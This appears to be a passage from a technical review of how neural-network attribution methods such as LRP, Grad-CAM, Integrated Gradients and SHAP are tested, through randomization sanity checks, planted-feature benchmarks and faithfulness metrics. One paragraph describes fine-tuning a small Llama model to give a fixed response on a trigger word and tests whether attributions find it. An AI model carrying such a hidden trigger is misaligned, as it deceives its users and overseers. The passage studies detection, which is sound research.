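| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | (0.70, 0.30) | (−0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | (0.37, 0.39) | (−0.52, 0.24) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | (−0.14, 0.12) | (−0.16, −0.18) |

With matrix A, the gap between the explanations shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, so they are almost identical after five layers. With one negative entry in the matrix, they are nearly at right angles.

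In general, multiplying by a non-negative matrix mixes its columns without subtracting anything, so the results lie between the columns. Each further multiplication narrows the range of possible directions. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any vector of scores v gives

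(cγᵀ)v = (γ · v)c

or, in words, always the vector c times some number. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so the size of that number makes no difference. At most, the later layers can flip the heatmap's sign.

The theorem concerns infinitely long products, but convergence can be fast. In a simulation with positive random matrices, seven multiplications made all directions equal up to rounding error. Layers of small filters converge more slowly than layers in which every unit is connected to every unit below, because each filter mixes only nearby positions.

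Sixt and colleagues then tested trained networks on 200 images. For each image, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. With the z⁺ version of LRP, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same, so a user could not learn from them why the network chose the cat rather than the dog.

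Several backward methods avoid this problem. DeepLIFT also separates positive and negative contributions, but they influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged. The basic LRP rule doesn't converge, because in networks built from standard components it is equivalent to Gradient × Input. Whether LRP responds to random weights in the later layers therefore depends on the version. A version that subtracts some negative contributions still converged at its most common settings, so having a few negative entries doesn't guarantee that a method will avoid convergence.

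The convergence also doesn't affect the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which only change the input and observe the output, are unaffected too. Disagreements among these methods, which include most of those used on tabular data, need another explanation.

Researchers have tried to restore sensitivity to the class by subtracting the heatmap for the other classes, or by using the basic LRP rule in the top layers only. Sixt and colleagues think neither repair solves the problem. With the mixed rules, randomizing the weights in VGG-16 mostly made whole regions of the heatmap stronger or weaker, while the fine detail stayed the same. They add that the problem may not matter in some applications. In a brain scan, for example, local, low-level features may be enough to show signs of Alzheimer's disease, because the disease affects the whole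 brain and the scan contains no conflicting evidence.

### When a correct heatmap should stay the same

The tests assume that a correct attribution would change when the weights or labels do. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the original tasks confounded the results. Using simple tasks of their own, they show that some of the conclusions may reflect the tasks rather than flaws in the methods. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, all the information is in the strokes, and the rest is black. A network trained on the true labels and one that has memorized shuffled labels both have to use the strokes, so a correct heatmap would highlight them for both networks.

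This objection is weaker against the findings on guided backpropagation and z⁺, because those findings also rest on proofs and on comparisons between classes within one trained network. It is stronger against the claim that a method fails just because its heatmap still shows the object.

Randomizing layers from the output toward the input causes a related problem, because it leaves the early layers trained for most of the test. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that similarity can remain deceptively high because this procedure preserves the structure of the input and the scale of the network's activations.

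In extreme cases, the input alone can determine how attribution scores rank, even in a linear model. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 9, 3 and 1, and all the weights are between 1 and 2 in absolute value. Ignoring signs, Gradient × Input gives scores of 9 to 18, 3 to 6, and 1 to 2. Randomizing the weights within this range therefore never changes the ranking by absolute value, and that rank correlation stays at 1. But each score is still exactly what its pixel contributes to the output, and the signs do change with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect when they multiplied images by random numbers, especially images with many black pixels. This explains much of the mixed result for Integrated Gradients, whose scores depend on the model but whose heatmaps have outlines that mostly reflect the image.

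Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs. One averages attributions over noisy copies of the input to reduce the influence of random fluctuations on the comparison. The other randomizes the whole network at once and measures whether the attribution becomes more complex, which avoids comparing two heatmaps. The second repair relies on the assumption that a network with random weights should produce a more disordered attribution.

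*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses another variant, which randomizes ten arbitrarily selected layers instead of starting from the output. It defines the change in the heatmap as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation, so a heatmap whose signs all flip counts as unchanged, even though evidence for the class has become evidence against it.

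### Recent tests and the choice of similarity measure

Recent studies show how much the result of a randomization test depends on the similarity measure, including for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer that produces its own heatmap. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps was still 0.963, which suggests that the heatmap doesn't depend on the weights. But the rank correlation of the patches was negative, and the two heatmaps shared only 10.9% of their top-scoring tenth of patches, about as many as expected by chance.

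Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth heatmaps without negative values. For example, the scores (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank three patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Integrated Gradients changed most in this study, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. The similarity stayed near 1 for RISE, which masks random parts of the image, and for one attention-based method, although their rankings also deteriorated.

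The original study contains a similar discrepancy. Adebayo and colleagues say that Grad-CAM passes, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and smooth, which could keep SSIM high even if the important regions move. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM and reports the rank correlation of absolute scores. With every layer of VGG-16 randomized, the highest correlation was 0.341, for a version of LRP. As with the three pixels, some of this correlation could come from the image and not from a failure to respond to the randomization.

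Other results are harder to attribute to the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, which turn visual features into class scores. For SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, the similarity between attributions before and after randomization was about 0.99 for edge directions and 1.00 for ranks. When two such different measures are both this high, the method is probably ignoring those layers.

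Two studies test new heatmaps for transformers and report that the heatmaps pass. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), randomizing the attention layers from the top down destroyed the heatmaps, judging by the examples shown. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the rank correlation with the original heatmaps was low after randomization, but the ordinary correlation was higher. Passing on one architecture is weak evidence that a method will pass on another, because some methods rely on components that other transformers may lack. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a new method and compares 14 methods on 10 architectures, concludes that no earlier method is reliable on every family of vision transformers.

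A low similarity can also be misleading. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would have a similarity near 0 after randomization and would seem to depend strongly on the weights, but its similarity would be near 0 even if the weights had not changed. A method with a large estimation error, such as KernelSHAP with too few samples, can look sensitive for the same reason. Running the method twice on the unchanged network and comparing the results would reveal this noise.

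### Gradients of the wrong output

A method can respond to every weight and still describe something other than the classifier's decision. A network usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then applies the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because exp(g) cancels out in the softmax. But it adds the gradient of g, which can be anything, to the gradient of each logit.

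For example, let the logits for two classes be f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = 0. The gradient of f₁ is (2, 0), which correctly suggests that only x₁ matters. Adding 10x₂ to both logits gives a network with the same probabilities for every input, but the gradient of f₁ is now (2, 10), and x₂ looks five times as important as x₁.

The method is correct here, because 10 is the true slope of the logit, but a single logit is the wrong target when the question is about the classification. Explaining the difference f₁ − f₂ solves the problem, because g cancels out and the gradient is (2, 0) for both networks. Contrastive attributions do this by design. Gradients of the loss also don't depend on g, but they are close to 0 when the network is very confident, so noise can easily dominate them.

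Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two networks with almost the same loss can have very different loss gradients. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The new slope is again correct, but only over a neighborhood too small to be of interest.

These constructions don't show what ordinary training produces. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful if they could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model more than how the network separates the classes. To test this, they trained some networks to have a better implicit model. The gradients of these networks identified which pixels were unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did.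 This supports the hypothesis, though the result depends on measuring importance by replacing pixels with an average value. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

### What failing and passing prove

Adebayo and colleagues explain their tests in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave a method's output the same. Every method has some, and a user can reject a method if one of them is incompatible with the task. Suppose someone swaps the weights for "cat" and "dog" in a network's last layer. The network now labels cats as dogs, and a developer looking for the fault needs an attribution that reflects the swap. A method that ignores the last layer produces the same heatmaps before and after, so it can't help, however the developer phrases the question.

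Failing a randomization test rules out a method only for questions that depend on the part of the network the method ignores. Guided backpropagation could still show which edges the early filters detect. But an auditor can't use it to show that a classifier relied on the lung and not on a hospital tag, because the heatmap might outline both for any diagnosis. The failure also matters only if randomizing the weights would have changed a correct attribution, and if the similarity measure captures what the user reads from the heatmap, such as the sign or the top-ranked regions.

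Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The gradient of a logit passes because it changes with the weights, but it can give a high score to a feature that has no effect on the probabilities. The gradient of the credit score would also pass, but an auditor can't tell from its score of 0 for job tenure whether the model uses that feature.

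## Tests on models with a known answer

An attribution is easier to check if someone knows beforehand which features the model uses. In the credit example, anyone who reads the formula can see that job tenure affects the score and that the applicant's postcode, which isn't in the formula, doesn't. A trained network has no readable formula, so researchers design the data or the network so that some features must influence the output, or can't. They then compare the attributions with these facts automatically, without human judges.

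*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes known answers about how the labels in the data arise from known answers about what the trained model does. Only the second kind can be used to measure faithfulness, since a model may learn something other than the rule behind its labels. The paper counts Cortez and Embrechts (2013) among the first attempts. They used formulas with known weights, but those weights show how important a feature is in general, not for a single prediction.

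### Planting a feature the model must use

A network trained on X-rays with a hospital tag might rely on the tag, the lung or both, so nobody can tell which heatmap is right. Some early tests overlooked this, including one from 2020 that paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal. Its designers assumed that the model relied on the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model trained on the same data could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone.

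They solve this by making the original features less informative. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). Then they add an artifact, such as a watermark, to the images with one of the new labels. If r = 0.5, the new labels are random and only the artifact predicts them. A model that classifies 190 of 200 test images correctly must be using the artifact, because the probability of guessing that well is far below one in a trillion. The model may also recognize the other class by the missing watermark, so an attribution counts as correct anywhere the watermark could have been.

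Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, each with one of five artifacts: a watermark, blur, dimming, a color shift or pixel noise. For the 70 networks with over 95% accuracy, they measured the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the artifact's region. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. On average, the region covered 40% of the image and received 69% of SHAP's attribution. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, although users need the most help with artifacts they can't easily see.

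They also tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text and are often read as attributions. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network's accuracy was over 97%, so it had to be using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In another version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on the training run.

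Rationale models did better. They select some words and then classify the text using only those. In the first test, most of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. When half of the articles were uninformative, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but they included some uninformative ones and missed some informative ones. A user would wrongly conclude from such a rationale that the uninformative articles had influenced the prediction.

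The image results are harder to interpret. Accuracy shows what determines the decision, but other features can also affect the score behind it, so a method that gives the watermark a share below 100% isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose the score is 10w plus 0.05 times each of 100 bird pixels, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and each pixel lies between −1 and 1. The pixels can change the score by at most 5 in either direction, so the watermark always determines the decision. Yet the gradient correctly gives 10 to the watermark and a total of 5 to the pixels, so the watermark's share is only 67%.

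### Inputs that cannot affect the output

It is easier to guarantee that a feature has no influence. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, start from an earlier test that arranges several images in a grid and measures how much positive attribution falls on the image of the class being explained. But the other images can still affect the output. If two images in the grid show dogs of different breeds, a heatmap that highlights both may be correct.

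DiFull runs each of four images in a grid through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier, so the score for the top-left image can't depend on the other three. The bottom-right image shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

Gradient-based methods did almost perfectly, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected image doesn't change the score. Grad-CAM highlighted both images of the class. It averages the gradients over the whole grid to get one weight for each type of visual feature, then applies that weight everywhere, so it can't distinguish the connected image from the disconnected one. Its heatmap may still show where the network detects features of the class, but it is wrong about which of them affected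 the score. RISE also credited disconnected pixels, because they appear in the same random masks as pixels that matter.

Passing this test proves little, because guided backpropagation also did almost perfectly even though its heatmaps barely depend on the class. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't measure how well a method distributes scores within the relevant image.

They also found that some of the apparent disagreement arises because the methods explain different parts of the network. Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods usually trace the output back to the pixels. In the original grid test, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did poorly at the pixels but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last convolutional layer.

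Blurring the pixel-level heatmaps had a similar effect. On the network VGG11, blurring raised the rank correlation between the localization scores of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.34 to 0.80, so the two methods now tended to succeed and fail on the same images. For Gradient × Input, blurring helped on VGG11 but not on networks with batch normalization, which recenters and rescales the signals between layers.

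The results on depth support the view that the methods answer different questions, though a user who sees a Grad-CAM heatmap stretched over a photograph will probably assume it describes pixels. Differences in depth don't explain why Grad-CAM highlights a disconnected image, since it also does so at the last layer.

### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright, who trace most disagreement to how methods measure effects, and especially to their baselines, tested the idea on simulated outcomes that are sums of separate effects plus random noise:

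Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + ε

The function g is a straight line, a bent line or a function with jumps, and some features are categories instead of numbers. The main simulations used 200 networks per setting, each trained on 12 features. Each feature's scores on 1,000 test cases were correlated with its true effects, βⱼg(xⱼ). A separate simulation with 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, tested whether each method ranked those ten highest.

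| Group | Examples | Tracking a feature's effect on each prediction | Finding the features that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to small changes | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Correlations near zero or negative | Very good, except SmoothGrad on categories |
| Fixed reference | Gradient × Input, LRP | Often good for linear effects, poor for nonlinear ones | Weak for nonlinear effects |
| Chosen reference | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Good with the average as baseline | Clearly weaker than Shapley-based methods |
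| Average prediction | DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients | Good, and best for weak effects | Most reliable overall |

The argument depends on the fact that correlations ignore constant shifts. Suppose Y = x₁ + x₂, and the features have averages of 2 and 0. For a person at (2, 1), a zero baseline gives scores of (2, 1), while a baseline of the averages gives (0, 1), which reverses the ranking. But across many people, each feature's two sets of scores differ only by a constant, so their correlation is 1. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern in real data on criminal reoffending. The methods often disagreed about the ranking of features, but their scores for each feature were highly correlated, except for those from the plain gradient methods.

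Data preparation can have the same effect as changing the baseline. If a developer subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, zero becomes the average value, and most methods agree. When Koenen and Wright left the features unscaled or only divided them by their largest absolute value, Gradient × Input and basic LRP became less accurate, particularly for complex effects. Using the average as the baseline corrected the problem for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Numbering a feature's categories also made the methods with a zero baseline less accurate, while giving each category its own column of zeros and ones worked well.

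These results support the claim about baselines. The gradient's poor correlations are also consistent with it, because a feature's slope in a linear model is the same for everyone, while its contribution varies from person to person.

Other results show failures that a different choice of baseline doesn't explain. Gradient × Input is supposed to divide the prediction among the features, but it did poorly on nonlinear effects even when the features were centered. A version of LRP that weights positive and negative contributions differently was sometimes no better than guessing.

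The simulations also make the claim look stronger than it is. If a model is a sum of separate effects, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline give identical scores by definition. The simulations include no functions such as min(x₁, x₂), for which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ even with the same baseline. The known answer also comes from the formula that generated the data rather than from the trained network, so a method that correctly described the network's mistakes would be rated lower.

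### Networks with weights set by hand

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the last problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so each network computes a known formula exactly. Each network isolates one kind of behavior, much as a unit test checks one part of a program. The correct scores come from replacing features with a baseline, usually zero.

Every method did well on a simple weighted sum. In a network where some features cancel the effects of others, the mean squared error was 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, 0.175 for Integrated Gradients and 0.470 for KernelSHAP. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so the gap between them points to estimation error.

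The benchmark also exposed a programming error. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give them no credit, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step to the probabilities instead of the logits. Applying it to the logits reduced the error to zero. A user who compared the two versions would see them disagree because one was wrong.

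They also fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Removing words one at a time gave the trigger word a score of 1.00, meaning it received all the attribution. Shapley value sampling gave it 0.67 and Integrated Gradients only 0.04, possibly because it averages over points between words, where the input isn't text. For a version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method scored above 0.08. That result is less informative because it is unclear how much this version relied on the trigger.

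### The choice of a correct amount

These tests can establish that a feature matters, but how much it matters depends on the question. Zhou and colleagues ran into this when they raised r above 0.5, so that both the bird and the artifact predicted the label. They write that the correct attribution then has no standard definition. For a perfect classifier at r = 0.8, their Shapley calculation gives the artifact at least 70% of the attribution, but another definition could give less.

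In their September 2026 benchmark, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the correct score as the change in the model's output after a specific intervention. For tabular data, they divide each feature's range into 100 steps and lower the feature by one step. The plain gradient had a similarity of 0.980 to the correct scores, where 1 is perfect, and Integrated Gradients had 0.642. But lowering a feature by one small step measures almost the same thing as the gradient, while Integrated Gradients measured each feature's contribution to the change in output from a baseline of zero.

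The formula behind their data shows how much this matters. The label depends on whether

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

is above 0.6. At the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the features' shares of the total change in this sum are:

| Intervention | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by one step | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Set the feature to zero | 65% | 23% | 12% |

A method that returned the second row exactly would have a similarity of only 0.36 to the first, so the benchmark's low score for Integrated Gradients is weak evidence of error.

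The ranking of methods also depends on the measure used. On black-and-white pictures of birds, LIME had the lowest score on the same similarity measure (0.293) but the highest on a measure of how well it separated relevant from irrelevant regions (0.932). The plain gradient scored higher than LIME on the first measure (0.378) but no better than chance on the second (0.500).

Other recent benchmarks make similar choices. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) calculates the correct scores for its nonlinear datasets by multiplying slopes by feature values, which favors methods related to Gradient × Input. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and counts any attribution to the background as an error, because the background doesn't predict the shape. But a trained network may respond to uninformative pixels. In a similar test by Lee and colleagues, about 95% of the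 total attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% did for a vision transformer. The test can't show whether the methods failed on the transformer or the transformer used the background.

Tests with features that cannot affect the output depend much less on the question being asked. The slope is zero for such a feature, and so is the effect of replacing it with any baseline or random values. The main exception is conditional removal, which can credit unused features.

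## Faithfulness scores and the removal choices built into them

An auditor of a bank's deployed credit model can't plant a feature in it and usually can't read the right attribution off its weights. In such cases, researchers usually turn to faithfulness metrics, which require only the model and some inputs. But someone still has to decide what to replace an altered feature with, which is the same removal choice that attribution methods disagree about.

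### How the metrics work

The deletion test removes features step by step, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe a common summary of the resulting curve, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one input, it is

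AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals, and k runs from 1 to L. Take the credit score f = 4·min(x₁, 1) + x₂ at (2, 1), where x₁ is years in the job and x₂ the number of guarantors, and let removal mean setting a feature to zero. Removing the job first takes the output from 5 to 1 and then to 0, so the AOPC is (4 + 5)/3 = 3. Removing the guarantor first takes it from 5 to 4 and then to 0, for an AOPC of 2.

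Researchers also run the test in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked features first, where a slow fall in the model's output is good. The insertion test starts from an emptied input, such as a blurred image, and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a fast rise is good. For images, all these tests typically replace pixels with a fixed color, a blur or random noise.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from a 2020 benchmark for language models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares them with six other metrics. Both scores start from a set R of words that an explanation selects, such as the three with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is how much deleting R lowers the predicted class's probability, and sufficiency is how much deleting everything except R lowers it. The first drop should be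 large and the second small. The deleted words are not replaced, so the model has to classify a shorter, often ungrammatical text.

Infidelity tests the scores themselves and not only their order. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the resulting drop in output with the drop that the scores φ predict:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

Lower scores are better. Each feature is replaced by its original value minus the sampled value of I, so the user decides how features are removed by choosing the distribution of I.

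All of these metrics run the original model on altered inputs. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training image with a fixed value, the average color, and trains a new network with the same structure on the result. If the attribution method ranked the important pixels highest, the new network should be much less accurate. The altered images no longer differ from the training data, but every step of the test requires another training run. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that ROAR evaluates a method as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

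Retraining also changes what the test measures. ROAR measures whether the remaining data still contain the information in the removed feature, not whether the original model used that feature. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model is f = x₁. The attribution (1, 0) describes this model perfectly. But if someone removes x₁ and retrains, the new model can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so x₁ looks unimportant under ROAR.

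The pattern of blanked-out pixels can also reveal the label. If a method always highlights the ears of cats and the muzzles of dogs, the new network can learn to tell the animals apart by where the blanks are. ROAD (remove and debias), a 2022 successor that skips the retraining, reduces this leak by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, which makes the blanks hard to detect. This way of filling blanks has no direct equivalent for a loan application, because the fields don't have neighbors as pixels do.

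### When the removal choice picks the winner

In the credit example, the gradient ranks the guarantor first, while occlusion with a zero baseline ranks the job first. Someone might test which ranking is more faithful by changing each ranking's top feature and seeing how much the output changes.

Each method scores higher when the test makes the same kind of change as the method does. If the test sets the feature to zero, occlusion scores higher, because removing its top feature, years in the job, lowers the output by 4, while removing the gradient's top feature, the number of guarantors, lowers it by only 1. If the test shifts the feature by 0.5 in either direction, the gradient scores higher, because the shift leaves the output at 5 when applied to years in the job but moves it by 0.5 when applied to the number of guarantors.

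The same is true of infidelity. The table adds a third attribution, the average slope between zero and the input. Each test changes one of the two features, chosen with equal probability.

| Attribution | Infidelity, feature set to zero | Infidelity, feature shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (0, 1) | 8 | 0 |
| Average slope (2, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion (4, 1) | 8 | 2 |

Occlusion does as badly as the gradient in the test with zeros, even though its scores are exactly the drops caused by setting each feature to zero. This is because infidelity multiplies each score by the size of the change, which treats the score as a slope. It treats the 4 as 4 points per year, so it predicts a drop of 8 for two years when the actual drop is 4. The metric therefore builds in an assumption about the units of the scores as well as a removal choice.

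For any distribution of I, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the linear fit to the model's changes over that distribution, so choosing the distribution determines which attribution scores best. The choice of replacement has the same effect in a metric that correlates each pixel's score with the drop in output from replacing that pixel alone. Occlusion with the same replacement returns those drops as its scores, so its correlation is 1 by definition.

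Han and colleagues tested the effect of the removal choice on trained models. They used the World Health Organization data on life expectancy (2,938 records, 20 features) and the HELOC data (9,871 applications for home equity credit lines, 24 features). The HELOC models predicted whether people would avoid falling 90 days behind on their payments. For each dataset, they trained one linear or logistic regression and three neural networks. They explained 100 test predictions with each method, changed the k features that the method ranked highest, and measured how far the prediction moved. Then they did the same with the k lowest-ranked features, where a small movement is good.

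When Han and colleagues set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The pattern was consistent across both datasets, the different models, and the tests of high-ranked and low-ranked features. They conclude that the kind of perturbation used in the evaluation "directly determines explanation method performance".

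For the linear models, the result was almost inevitable. With f = x₁ + 3x₂ at (6, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so a method that returns (6, 3) must score best when the test sets features to zero. Noise of equal width moves the output three times as much through x₂ as through x₁, so a method that returns (1, 3) must score best when the test adds noise. The neural networks are a better test because neither Integrated Gradients nor LIME is defined by setting the top k features to zero, yet both still did well when features were removed that way.

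The experiment doesn't show that zero was a sensible replacement. Han and colleagues rescaled every feature to a range from 0 to 1, so zero presumably stood for the lowest value in the data. For infant mortality, zero would then mean the lowest rate of any country in the data, which few people would choose to represent missing information.

### Disagreement among the metrics

Metrics can contradict each other even when they use the same removal choice. Suppose a product review contains the words "durable", "excellent" and "superb", and a model gives it a probability of 0.9 of being positive. The probability is 0.1 for an empty text. "Durable" adds 0.3, and "excellent" and "superb" add 0.5 whether one or both are present. One explanation selects "excellent" and another selects "durable".

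| Selected word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0 | 0.3 |
| durable | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Deleting "excellent" changes nothing as long as "superb" remains, so "durable" scores higher on comprehensiveness. But "excellent" alone supports the prediction better than "durable" alone, so "excellent" scores higher on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations. The scores conflict here because "excellent" and "superb" interact. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (2026) traces disagreement among methods and metrics to interactions between groups of features.

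Such conflicts also occur in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr and colleagues (2023) compared metrics on tabular classification tasks and found that they disagreed, which leaves users unsure which explanation is most faithful.

Tomsett and colleagues studied the problem in more detail for images. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored four attribution methods on 10,000 test images. As a control, they also scored an edge detector, which ignores the network. They replaced pixels with either the average color of the dataset or random colors.

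Which attribution method scored best depended on the color used to replace the removed pixels. When the deletion test removed the highest-ranked pixels first, Gradient × Input scored best with the average color, and SHAP scored best with random colors. For the same attribution method, the correlation between these two versions of the test across images was between 0.58 and 0.77. The correlation between the deletion test and the metric that replaces one pixel at a time was lower, between 0 and 0.34.

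Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first roughly reversed the order of the methods. The edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition now had the best scores and Gradient × Input the worst. Tomsett and colleagues think this happened partly because edge-like heatmaps give low scores to large areas of uniform color, and painting such areas in the average color removes little information. The edge detector is therefore fairly good at finding pixels that can change without much effect. But it would produce the same heatmap for any network, so its good score is not evidence of how this one works. Deep Taylor Decomposition is one of the methods whose heatmaps hardly depend on the predicted class, so its good score is just as hard to accept as a sign of faithfulness.

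The treatment of negative scores also affects the results. According to Koenen and Wright, evaluations usually rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. Tomsett and colleagues instead counted the most negative pixels as the least relevant. Removing evidence against a class should raise its probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could barely rise on those. Under this rule, Gradient × Input and SHAP did worse than a random order, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident.

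Tomsett and colleagues also measured how consistently each metric ranks the methods across images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that agree no more than chance. Values below about 0.65 are usually considered unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they excluded the edge detector, which consistently ranked low in the test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels first.

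A low alpha may come from a flaw in the metric or from real differences between images, since one method may describe the network better on frogs and another on trucks. In either case, a method's high average score is weak evidence that its heatmap for a particular image is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present the results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

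### Inputs unlike the training data

Like marginal removal, a faithfulness metric can combine feature values that never occur together. Suppose that every past applicant with a guarantor had been in work for at least a year. Then no real applicant resembles (0, 1), and training has done little to determine the model's output there. If a network returned 6 for that input, job tenure would appear to count against the applicant in the deletion test, although the network's outputs may be sensible for every real applicant. Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal address this problem in a 2021 paper on explainability and out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training. Shanklin and colleagues cite that paper among the works showing that such inputs can affect faithfulness evaluations.

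*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a July 2026 study of flood detection, uses a network that labels each pixel of a radar image as water or background. The researchers first tried to delete regions by adding Gaussian noise, a common choice. The network then classified the noisy regions as water regardless of what they had shown before, and failed to detect real water reliably. A deletion test with this noise would have measured how the network responds to noise.

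They switched to a replacement that turns each class into the other. Water pixels received the image's average background value, and background pixels received its average water value. With this test, they evaluated heatmaps that differed only in how the heatmap method had replaced patches of the image:

- the lowest value in the image
- the average background value
- a random value typical of the surroundings
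- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order

The heatmaps contradicted each other, and in some scenes the sign of water's contribution depended on the replacement. The researchers then removed regions from 44 test images in order of importance and tracked the overlap between predicted and true water, where 1 is perfect. With the lowest value as the replacement, the heatmaps ranked background above water, and the overlap stayed near 0.8 for much of the test. With the average background value, the overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 10% of removals in scenes with scattered spots of water, but it declined slowly in three of the five types of scene. No replacement was more faithful in general, though heatmaps that ranked water first did better.

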